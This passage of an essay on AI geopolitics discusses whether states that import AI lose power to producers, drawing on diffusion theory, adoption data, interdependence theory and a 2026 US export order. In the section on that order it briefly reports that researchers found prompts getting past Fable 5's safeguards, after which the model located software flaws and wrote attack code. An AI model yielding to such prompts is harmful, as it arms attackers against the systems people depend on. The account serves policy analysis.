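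The last case is the contest between the United States and Japan in computing. By the late 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that American universities trained many more software engineers, so computers spread faster through the rest of the American economy. He supplements the cases with statistical analysis, according to the description of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* by the Elliott School at his university.

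Three revolutions are a small sample, and the United States came out ahead in two of them. Both successes also have other explanations. The United States of 1900 had a larger population than Germany, a huge domestic market and abundant raw materials. Japan's growth collapsed after a crash in share and land prices, and its banks spent years lending to firms that would otherwise have failed. It is also debatable which technologies were decisive. A leading-sector theorist could argue against Ding that steel and cars were the new industries that mattered in 1900, and that American firms led the world in both.

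The evidence has a bigger gap for importing states, because every winner was also a major producer. Britain made its own machines, and American firms made the machine tools of 1900 and, in the 1990s, most of the world's microprocessors and operating systems. The cases suggest that strength in producing a few advanced goods was not enough for Germany or Japan, but they include no country that kept importing a general-purpose technology, used it better than its maker and overtook the maker. The United States came closest, since it began the nineteenth century by importing British machines and methods, but it was making its own long before it became richer than Britain.

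### Horowitz on military innovation

Armed forces have often failed to exploit their own inventions. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with adoption-capacity theory, in which adoption depends on an innovation's financial cost and on how much organisational change it requires. The cost depends partly on whether a military can buy the underlying technology commercially or has to develop it alone. Horowitz expects change to be harder for organisations that are older, spend little on experiments or define their task narrowly.

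| Innovation | Financial cost | Organisational change | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | A few states that could pay and chose to |
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Very few navies |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Mostly newer militant groups |

The aircraft carrier is the most useful example for the question of production. Britain's Royal Navy built the first ship with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades the air force controlled its planes, and the navy still treated the battleship as its main weapon. By 1941 the American and Japanese navies were well ahead in using carriers as the centre of a fleet. Both could afford to build their own, however, so the case shows an inventor losing its lead to other producers and is little guide to how a navy that had to buy its carriers would have done.

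Horowitz expects that innovations which are expensive but need little reorganisation will favour countries that are already rich and powerful. Innovations that need a great deal of reorganisation can upset the existing order, because a strong military may have the money to adopt them but be unable to reorganise.

Training a frontier model costs far more than nearly any importing state can spend, but renting one or running an open-weight model is comparatively cheap. Armed forces can use AI to write reports faster without changing much, but using it to coordinate thousands of drones requires them to rewrite their doctrine, training and chain of command, which takes more than money. The theory therefore implies that importing states have a real chance to compete in demanding uses, as long as they can obtain the models and hardware.

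### Organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI models will. They regard advanced AI as transformative, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available.

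Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask what prevents faster testing, including testing in computer simulations, and how to rethink the regulators. A state that imports AI is as free to do this as one that produces it. If South Korea halved the length of its trials while American trials stayed the same length, Korean patients might be the first to benefit from a drug found with an American model.

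The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species with a will of its own.

The 2026 essay announces a research programme, and its claim about pace is more a premise of that programme than a finding. The programme is meant to measure whether organisations are the bottleneck. The essay acknowledges that others, including many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. History so far supports the essay's claim, but no earlier technology could do part of the reorganising itself.

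### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft publishes the broadest international comparison of AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines AI use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft estimates this share from anonymous data on software use, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies.

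The table combines that report with second-quarter 2026 figures from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and a September 2026 article by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์. The Chinese figure comes from an earlier round, reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

| Country | Share of people aged 15 to 64 using AI | Period |
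|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Singapore | 64.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Norway | 48.6% | First quarter of 2026 |
| France | 47.8% | First quarter of 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | First quarter of 2026 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| United States | 33.0% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Germany | 31.1% | First quarter of 2026 |
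| Japan | 24.7% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| World | 18.8% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| China | 15.4% | First half of 2025 |
| Thailand | 13.4% | Second quarter of 2026 |

Many importing states therefore use AI more widely than either producer state. The United States ranked only 21st in both quarters, and all twenty countries above it in the first quarter were importers. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* contrasts this rank with American leadership in AI innovation. China's rate was close to the world average of 15.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, when the American rate was 26.3 per cent. The Chinese estimate is less certain than most because Microsoft's coverage is thin in parts of China, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes.

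A low rank for China would fit Ding's other work. In a 2023 article on what he calls China's "diffusion deficit", he found that the country's average world rank was about 14th on indicators of innovation, but only about 47th on indicators of how well it spreads technology through its economy.

Microsoft's measure has an important weakness as a guide to power because it counts someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 comes closer to measuring how heavily people use AI. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered, so a score of 1 means average use per person. Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea also scored slightly above the United States. The index is over a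 year old and covers only Claude, which is not sold in China. Still, some importers rank above the United States in AI use per person on two quite different measures.

These leaders are mostly small and rich. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP, so some of the pattern reflects wealth that these countries already had. The Emirates have fewer than 7 million users and Singapore fewer than 3 million, while the third of working-age Americans who use AI number more than 70 million. China had about 150 million users, even with a usage rate of 15.4 per cent. High use per person can make Singapore richer and better governed, but Singapore is too small to become a great power, and Ding's theory concerns countries already large enough to compete for that position.

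Producers' decisions also affect how fast importing countries adopt AI. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. On one set of exam questions, the gap between English and Japanese accuracy fell from 20 percentage points with an early OpenAI model to 9 with GPT-4o. Microsoft attributes part of the later growth in AI use in Japan to better performance in Japanese. If producers neglect an importing country's language, that country may adopt AI slowly even if its institutions are good.

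Poorer countries face more basic obstacles. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the global North used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in the South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's figures also show that 70.1 per cent of people in the North have basic digital skills, against 48.2 per cent in the South. If all AI users have these skills, about 39 per cent of digitally skilled people in the North use AI, compared with 32 per cent in the South. Most of the gap would then come from a lack of digital skills, internet access and electricity, and cheaper or better models would do little to close it.

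### Why productivity figures do not settle the question

If producing AI gave a country an economic advantage beyond that of using it, output per hour should be growing faster in the United States than in countries that import AI and use it at least as much, though the effect would be hard to detect in the 2026 figures. In a survey from late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that American workers who used generative AI saved an average of 5.4 per cent of their working hours. If every user in Microsoft's count became that much more productive, output would be about 1.8 per cent higher in the United States and 2.6 per cent higher in France.

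The difference of 0.8 per cent would have built up over several years, while American productivity growth can change by a percentage point from one year to the next. Today's agents probably save more time than the chatbots of 2024, but the calculation also assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

American productivity has grown faster than Europe's for most of the period since the mid-1990s, so faster growth in 2026 would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Heavy spending on data centres also raises American output, but this gain comes from hosting AI production and is separate from any gain from using AI in American offices and factories.

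The effects of using AI should appear earliest in software. Developers in Japan, which imports AI, uploaded 129 per cent more code changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in early 2026 than a year before, while the worldwide increase was 78 per cent. Uploads measure activity rather than value, and the increase does not show Japan's starting level. Still, these figures do not suggest that a country needs its own frontier models for its programmers to benefit.

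### Agents that need less skill

Ding's theory depends on a shortage of people who can adapt a technology to particular uses. AI might supply much of that skill itself. A hospital needed programmers to computerise its records in 1995, but today it can describe a new scheduling system to an AI agent that writes and tests the code. Microsoft reports that coding agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human input and increasingly coordinate other agents, and that people who are not developers now build software by describing what they want. Monthly code contributions linked to such agents on GitHub rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

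If agents keep improving, countries with few engineers could adopt AI much faster than they adopted computers. That would help Vietnam or Kenya catch up with richer importers, but it would also erode the advantage that importers with excellent engineers were counting on. Compute would replace skill as the scarce input, because agents that run all day need about a hundred times as much compute as chatbots do, and the United States owns most of it.

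So far, AI agents seem to have increased the demand for skilled people, at least in software. The number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was about 4 per cent higher than a year before. Microsoft, which sells such agents and owns GitHub, attributes the growth to organisations ordering more software as it becomes cheaper, but warns that it is too early to know the full effect.

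Kapoor and colleagues give another reason to expect skilled people to stay important. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Deciding how a tax office should work once it adopts AI is open-ended, and officials, unions and courts all have a say in it. Even if an agent drafts the new procedure in an afternoon, the staff might not accept it.

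### Machines that their makers could not recall

The makers of earlier technologies had much less control over them after a sale. Britain banned the emigration of skilled artisans until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in an English mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789, and built spinning machinery in Rhode Island. Nobody in Britain could then stop it from running. An open-weight model gives its user similar security, but a supplier can withdraw a rented model within hours.

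Goods that users consume are a closer parallel to rented AI. Britain and the United States bought most of their dyes from Germany before 1914. The First World War cut off that supply and their textile makers ran short of dye, but within a few years both countries had built large dye industries. They already had chemists and factories to build on, and the German dyes they were copying did not improve every month.

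### When users can outdo producers

A country's gain from AI per person is roughly the share of its people who use it multiplied by the average gain per user. At mid-2026 usage rates, the average American user would have to gain 1.95 times as much as the average Singaporean user for the United States to match Singapore, and 1.23 times as much as the average South Korean user to match South Korea. A smaller share of people use AI in Japan than in the United States, so Japan would have to gain a third more per user to keep level.

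Differences in how people use AI could easily be that large, but differences in the models are probably much smaller as long as producers sell their best models abroad and compete on price. Under those conditions, Ding is probably right that good institutions and a broad base of skills matter more than having built the model, especially for countries large enough to turn higher productivity into power. Wide use abroad may also help producers improve their models, which would give them part of the benefit.

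The balance shifts towards producers if they keep their best models at home and those models are worth two or three times as much to a user as anything on sale abroad. It also shifts towards them if agents do most of the work and chips become the main limit on adoption. In late 2026, the best models are not worth that much more in most office work, though they may be in hacking or AI research. Chips already limit how much nearly every importing state can use agents.

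Using AI well also increases a country's resources more than its freedom of action. The United Arab Emirates is the heaviest user in Microsoft's ranking, but Song and colleagues report that it had to accept export controls and limits on its collaboration with China to obtain secure access to American frontier compute.

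## When buying AI from abroad gives the seller power

The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions because it wanted chips it could not get in the same quantity anywhere else. Economists and political scientists have long tried to explain when a trading partner can win concessions like these, and most of their answers depend on how much each side would lose if the trade stopped.

### How trade produces influence

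The economist Albert Hirschman's classic *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes two ways in which trade can make a state more powerful. The *supply effect* is that imports give the state more of what it needs in a conflict, such as metals for weapons. The *influence effect* is that the state's trading partner will make concessions to keep it from stopping the trade. This effect grows with the partner's gain from the trade, the time and pain it would take to adjust to a stoppage, and the political power of the groups that depend on the trade.

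Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with its poorer neighbours in the 1930s. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 per cent of Germany's. Germany often paid above the world price for Bulgarian farm goods. This increased Germany's influence because Bulgaria then had more to lose if the trade stopped.

Cheap AI could have the same effect. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, points out that high-performance AI has so far been heavily subsidised. A company that reorganises its work around an underpriced service will find it harder to give up later.

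In 1978 Hirschman wrote that he had overlooked a limit on the dominant country's power. The dependent country pays much closer attention to the relationship, so it may try harder to escape than the dominant country tries to keep it dependent.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of exposure in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). *Sensitivity* is the harm an outside change does before a country has adjusted its policies, and *vulnerability* is the harm that remains afterwards. If two countries each import 35 per cent of their oil, a price rise hurts both at first, but if one can turn to domestic wells at moderate cost, it is much less vulnerable than the other.

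To see the difference for AI, suppose a country produces 1,000 units of output a year, 60 of which depend on AI from a foreign supplier, and the supplier then cuts off access.

| The country's position | Loss while work stands still | Loss from using a weaker substitute | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs three months to install a substitute 80% as good | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Has already installed a substitute 80% as good | 0 | 12 | 12 |
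| Has already installed a substitute 95% as good | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The unprepared country loses 2.4 per cent of its output in the first year, enough to cause a recession. In the second year it loses 1.2 per cent, the same as the country that had prepared. That recurring loss is its vulnerability. The extra 1.2 per cent it lost in the first year came from being unprepared.

A supplier that cuts off a customer also loses sales. Suppose the supplier's economy produces 10,000 a year and the customer was paying it 6. The supplier loses 0.06 per cent of its output, while an unprepared customer loses 2.4 per cent, a share 40 times as large. A customer with a substitute 95 per cent as good loses 0.3 per cent, five times the supplier's share. These figures leave out what the customer saves in fees and spends on the substitute.

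All three countries use AI equally heavily, so heavy use alone does not give the supplier power. The quality of the substitute matters more. Because small differences in reliability add up over a long job, a model with 95 per cent of the leading model's test score might be able to do much less than 95 per cent of the leading model's work.

### Denying access and watching the traffic

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why a few states can have this kind of power over many others at once. Global networks often run through a small number of hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out (the *chokepoint effect*) and read what passes through (the *panopticon effect*, named after a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate).

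Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Rented AI allows both effects. Customers send their letters, code and plans to the supplier's computers, and the supplier may keep copies. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days to detect attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It had a good reason, but this means it holds foreign customers' requests that American authorities might legally demand.

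A state that cuts off a foreign customer can no longer gather information from that customer's use of the service. Surveillance is also less likely than a cut-off to drive customers away, because they may never learn of it. A government that values the information therefore has a reason to keep the service running, and it may be using its position even if it never cuts anyone off.

### The order of 12 June 2026

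On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

The US government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code that demonstrated an attack.

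*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic described the technique as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from China.

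Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, used either model. Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Even the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, according to *The Once and Future Fable*, a commentary on the affair.

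Companies could not always tell whether the order affected them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to look for internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that sent requests to the two models. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been relying on Fable 5 without having chosen it.

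On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the requirements again.

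The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing and research. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos had to wait longer, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

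OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process without receiving an order. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI says it did this at the government's request and objects to making such a process permanent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration cleared a wide release less than two weeks later and that OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

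### Did the government have the authority?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

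Mayer Brown found the department's use of both grounds novel. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export, as long as they did not receive the underlying technology or code. Companies around the world had relied on those opinions. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote use, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Japanese.

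Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but thinks it depends on what the order controlled. The weights are the easiest thing to treat as technology under export law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary customers. The government could more plausibly argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. But to justify banning all foreign use on that ground, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of product, with both civilian and military uses, that they exist to govern.

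On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

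No court settled the matter in time to help customers. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the order a week later.

Weak legal authority would give an importing state little protection, since Anthropic complied within hours and a lawsuit takes weeks at best. OpenAI's case also suggests that the government can often get what it wants by asking, because a company has good reason to agree when a competitor has just lost its best product.

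### How allied governments reacted

The order cut off close allies along with everyone else. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. On 14 June Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). He wanted Canada to build its own capacity and find more suppliers.

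The leaders of the G7 group of large advanced economies met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. President Emmanuel Macron argued that broader access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make firms release powerful models responsibly, and said both sides would benefit if Europe used the best models.

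So several allies first responded by asking for readmission while talking about independence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the EU had already launched its plans to reduce reliance on foreign technology at the start of June. The order therefore did not cause those plans, but it may have made it easier for governments to pay for such efforts.

A permanent list of trusted partners would probably give Washington more influence than the order did, because countries on the list could lose their place and others would have a reason to try to join.

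### A cut-off without a demand

The June order showed that the United States can cut off even allies and customers who have done nothing wrong, without a new law, a vote or another government's agreement.

The order did not test whether this capacity produces influence, because Washington asked nothing of any foreign state and only Anthropic had to change its behaviour. Customers also lost unusually little, because other models were still available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time to build much around it.

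Smaller cases have lasted longer. The French council cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 to comply with an American executive order but soon obtained a licence to resume. It also cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council thinks a large or lengthy cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely.

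The record of economic sanctions suggests that cutting off trade often fails to change a government's policy. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that about a third of some 200 episodes since the First World War had at least partly succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier re-examined 40 successes claimed in a previous edition and accepted only five. Both counts probably understate the influence of suppliers, because a threat that works quickly may never lead to sanctions or become public.

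Better evidence of influence over AI comes from bargains made before a sale. G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, with the support of the US government. G42 wanted American chips and models enough to give up its Chinese partners without anyone having to cut off its supply, which is the influence effect as Hirschman described it.

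### The three-tier export rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to standardize such bargains by publishing a rule that divided the world into three groups and set how many advanced AI chips each could buy.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, France and Germany | Almost unrestricted |
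| Second | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country up to 2027, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and about 20 other countries | Sales effectively banned |

Countries in the second group could double their limit by signing an agreement with the US government on security and export controls. Approved data-centre operators could buy more, but an American cloud company could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries.

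The limit would have mattered more as AI agents spread. Under the earlier assumptions for a country of 20 million office workers, 50,000 chips could provide chatbots for about 83 million people but all-day agents for only about 800,000. A large country such as India would have needed American permission to buy many more chips.

The rule would have given the United States more influence than a sudden cut-off, because it offered governments rewards for cooperation and set out how to earn them. It also showed most of the world's countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, that the United States did not fully trust them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its reasons included the insult to dozens of countries and the burden on American companies. Thirteen months later, the administration imposed a licence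 requirement that treated Britain and China the same.

These reversals make it harder to turn access into influence. A foreign government has little reason to make concessions for a place on a list that the current administration or the next one may abolish.

### What a cut-off costs the seller

A supplier that cuts off one customer immediately loses that customer's payments, but it may lose more if its other customers react by buying elsewhere. In the hypothetical above, the supplier gave up sales of 6 a year. Suppose it also sells AI worth 300 a year to other countries, and they respond by moving a tenth of their spending elsewhere. The supplier then loses another 30 a year, five times what it lost from the original target.

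CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies relations between Europe and America, argues that the June order gave foreigners good reason to doubt that American suppliers are reliable, and that Chinese competitors gained ground during the affair. But there is little sign so far that foreign customers left in large numbers. Cloutier and colleagues later estimated that Anthropic's sales had passed $65 billion a year, which suggests that any loss of trust did not outweigh the demand for its models. Customers who stay may still prepare to leave by signing shorter contracts or writing software that works with several models, and these precautions would not show up in sales figures until the next crisis.

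Satellite navigation is a precedent for customers building substitutes because they distrust the supplier. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), so that receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. It then stopped, but it could still deny the signal in a region by other means, and in 2002 the EU approved its own system, Galileo, over American objections. In 2007 the United States said that it would buy new satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal in the old way. China completed its own global system in 2020.

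Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, cost more than €10 billion and began service only in December 2016, 14 years after its approval. It reduced American power without replacing GPS, because most new phones can use both systems and will still find their position if one fails. Europe could take that long because a position accurate to a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 2002. A national AI project that took 14 years to match a 2026 model would produce a system of very little value.

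The export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed faster. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so software companies generally sold foreigners versions with keys of only 40 bits. That allows about a trillion keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one such message in eight days with idle machines at several institutions. Foreign companies sold stronger products. By 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that they were losing sales for no gain in security, and the government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

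Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who opposed those controls, makes a similar argument about the order against Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He argues that restricting a single model will not help, because AI in general is becoming more capable. Graylin and Rosenwasser also think that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading (*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026).

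The comparison with encryption works well for models that anyone can download, but not for the rest of AI production. A few good mathematicians and programmers could write strong encryption on ordinary computers, whereas training a frontier model takes chips that foreigners mostly have to buy from American firms.

### Why AI is harder to stockpile than oil

Oil is the usual comparison for a resource that gives its sellers power. In October 1973 Arab producers stopped shipping oil to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries they accused of supporting Israel, and reduced their total output. The world price roughly quadrupled within months. Oil companies redirected cargoes from elsewhere to the embargoed countries, and most importers paid the higher price, so the embargo did not single out its targets very well. The June order had a similar problem, since it shut out Americans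 along with foreigners.

The importers then reduced their dependence. In 1974 the richer ones founded the International Energy Agency, which requires members that are net importers to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They drilled in Alaska and the North Sea, built nuclear power stations and used oil more efficiently. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third in 1985. Its members had gained a great deal of money while substitutes slowly grew, so the loss of share did not make the price rise a mistake for them.

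AI reaches importing states in several forms, and a reserve works differently for each.

| Import | Can the buyer store it? | What happens after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Yes, in tanks and caverns | The stock falls every day until it runs out |
| AI chips | Yes, by buying them early | They keep working for years but wear out and fall behind |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, at almost no cost | They never run out but fall behind newer models |
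| Rented AI | No | Work stops at once |

Downloaded weights are in one respect a better reserve than oil, because using them does not deplete them. But a country that stores a good model's weights and rents all its computing from American firms could not run the model if those firms cut off its access.

These differences affect when the seller's power is greatest. In the hypothetical cut-off of a rented service, the unprepared country loses 5 a month for the first three months and 1 a month after that, so the supplier must win its concession quickly. A ban on chip sales does the buyer almost no harm in the first month but more each year, as its machines age and its demand for AI grows. Threatening to cut off a rented service would therefore work best in a short crisis, when a government cannot wait three months for a substitute, while withholding chips is better suited to a contest that lasts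 for years.

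## What importing AI does to a country's economy

Even if its supply is never cut off, a country can still lose by importing AI if the supplier charges too much. When a foreign model takes over work that people at home used to do, the supplier receives part of their former wages and their employer saves the rest. The price of the AI determines how much each gets.

### A hypothetical import bill

Suppose wages make up 55 per cent of an importing state's GDP, and its firms and ministries use foreign AI to replace workers who earn a tenth of those wages. They stop paying wages worth 5.5 per cent of GDP. The table compares a competitive market, where the AI costs 20 per cent of the wages it replaces, with a monopoly, where it costs 90 per cent. In both cases, the government taxes wages at 35 per cent and the employers' savings at 25 per cent.

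| | AI costs 20% of the wage | AI costs 90% of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Paid abroad | 1.1% of GDP | 4.95% of GDP |
| Saved at home | 4.4% of GDP | 0.55% of GDP |
| Wage tax lost | 1.9% of GDP | 1.9% of GDP |
| Tax gained on the savings | 1.1% of GDP | 0.14% of GDP |
| Share of the lost wages that workers must earn elsewhere for the country to break even | 20% | 90% |

Until the displaced workers find new jobs, the government loses the same amount of wage tax under competition and monopoly. It can recover more than half of the loss by taxing the savings under competition, but almost none of it under monopoly.

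The last row follows from the import bill. The country produces the same goods as before but now pays a foreign supplier, so its income falls until the displaced workers produce something else. If AI suppliers compete, the country has a higher income than before once these workers earn a fifth of their old wages in new jobs, compared with nine-tenths under a monopoly.

The price also affects countries' relative power. Countries other than the United States and China together produce about twice as much as the United States. If they all had this import bill and bought from American firms, those firms would receive 2.2 per cent of American GDP under competition and 9.9 per cent under monopoly. If supplying the AI costs 20 per cent of the wage, the competitive revenue would only cover costs, while the monopoly revenue would include a profit of 7.7 per cent of American GDP, roughly twice what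 the United States spends on its armed forces.

### What limits the price

Even a firm with the only frontier model cannot charge more than its customers' best alternative would cost them. Suppose an open-weight model does the same job for 20 per cent of the wage, but correcting its extra mistakes costs another 15 per cent. An employer would then pay up to 35 per cent of the wage for a frontier model that avoided those mistakes. At that price, 1.9 per cent of GDP would go abroad and 3.6 per cent would stay in the country. A good open model therefore limits the price of the frontier model even for customers who never use the open one.

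In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost only twice as much per token as the best open-weight model, which suggests that alternatives limit what suppliers can charge for much office work. Where no open model can do the job, as was true of some hacking tasks for part of 2026, the price of another closed model or a human expert sets the limit.

AI is much cheaper relative to wages in rich countries than in poor ones. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, an agent that writes 10 million tokens a day would cost $25,000 over 250 working days, excluding input tokens. That is half of a $50,000 salary in a rich country but five times a $5,000 salary in a poor one. If the agent did the work of two or three people, it would cost about 20 per cent of their combined wages in the rich country but still more than their combined wages in the poor one, making it too expensive to replace them.

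Those ratios may not last long. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, cites March 2025 estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the model. But customers who always move to the newest model, or give it longer jobs, may not see their total bill fall.

Competition between model developers also does not reduce monopoly power further up the supply chain. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 75 per cent in its 2025 fiscal year. Every developer that rents or buys Nvidia's chips passes some of the cost of that margin on to its customers. An importing state that runs a free model in its own data centre keeps the spending on staff, buildings and perhaps electricity at home, but still pays Nvidia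 for the chips.

### Korinek and Stiglitz on labour-saving technology

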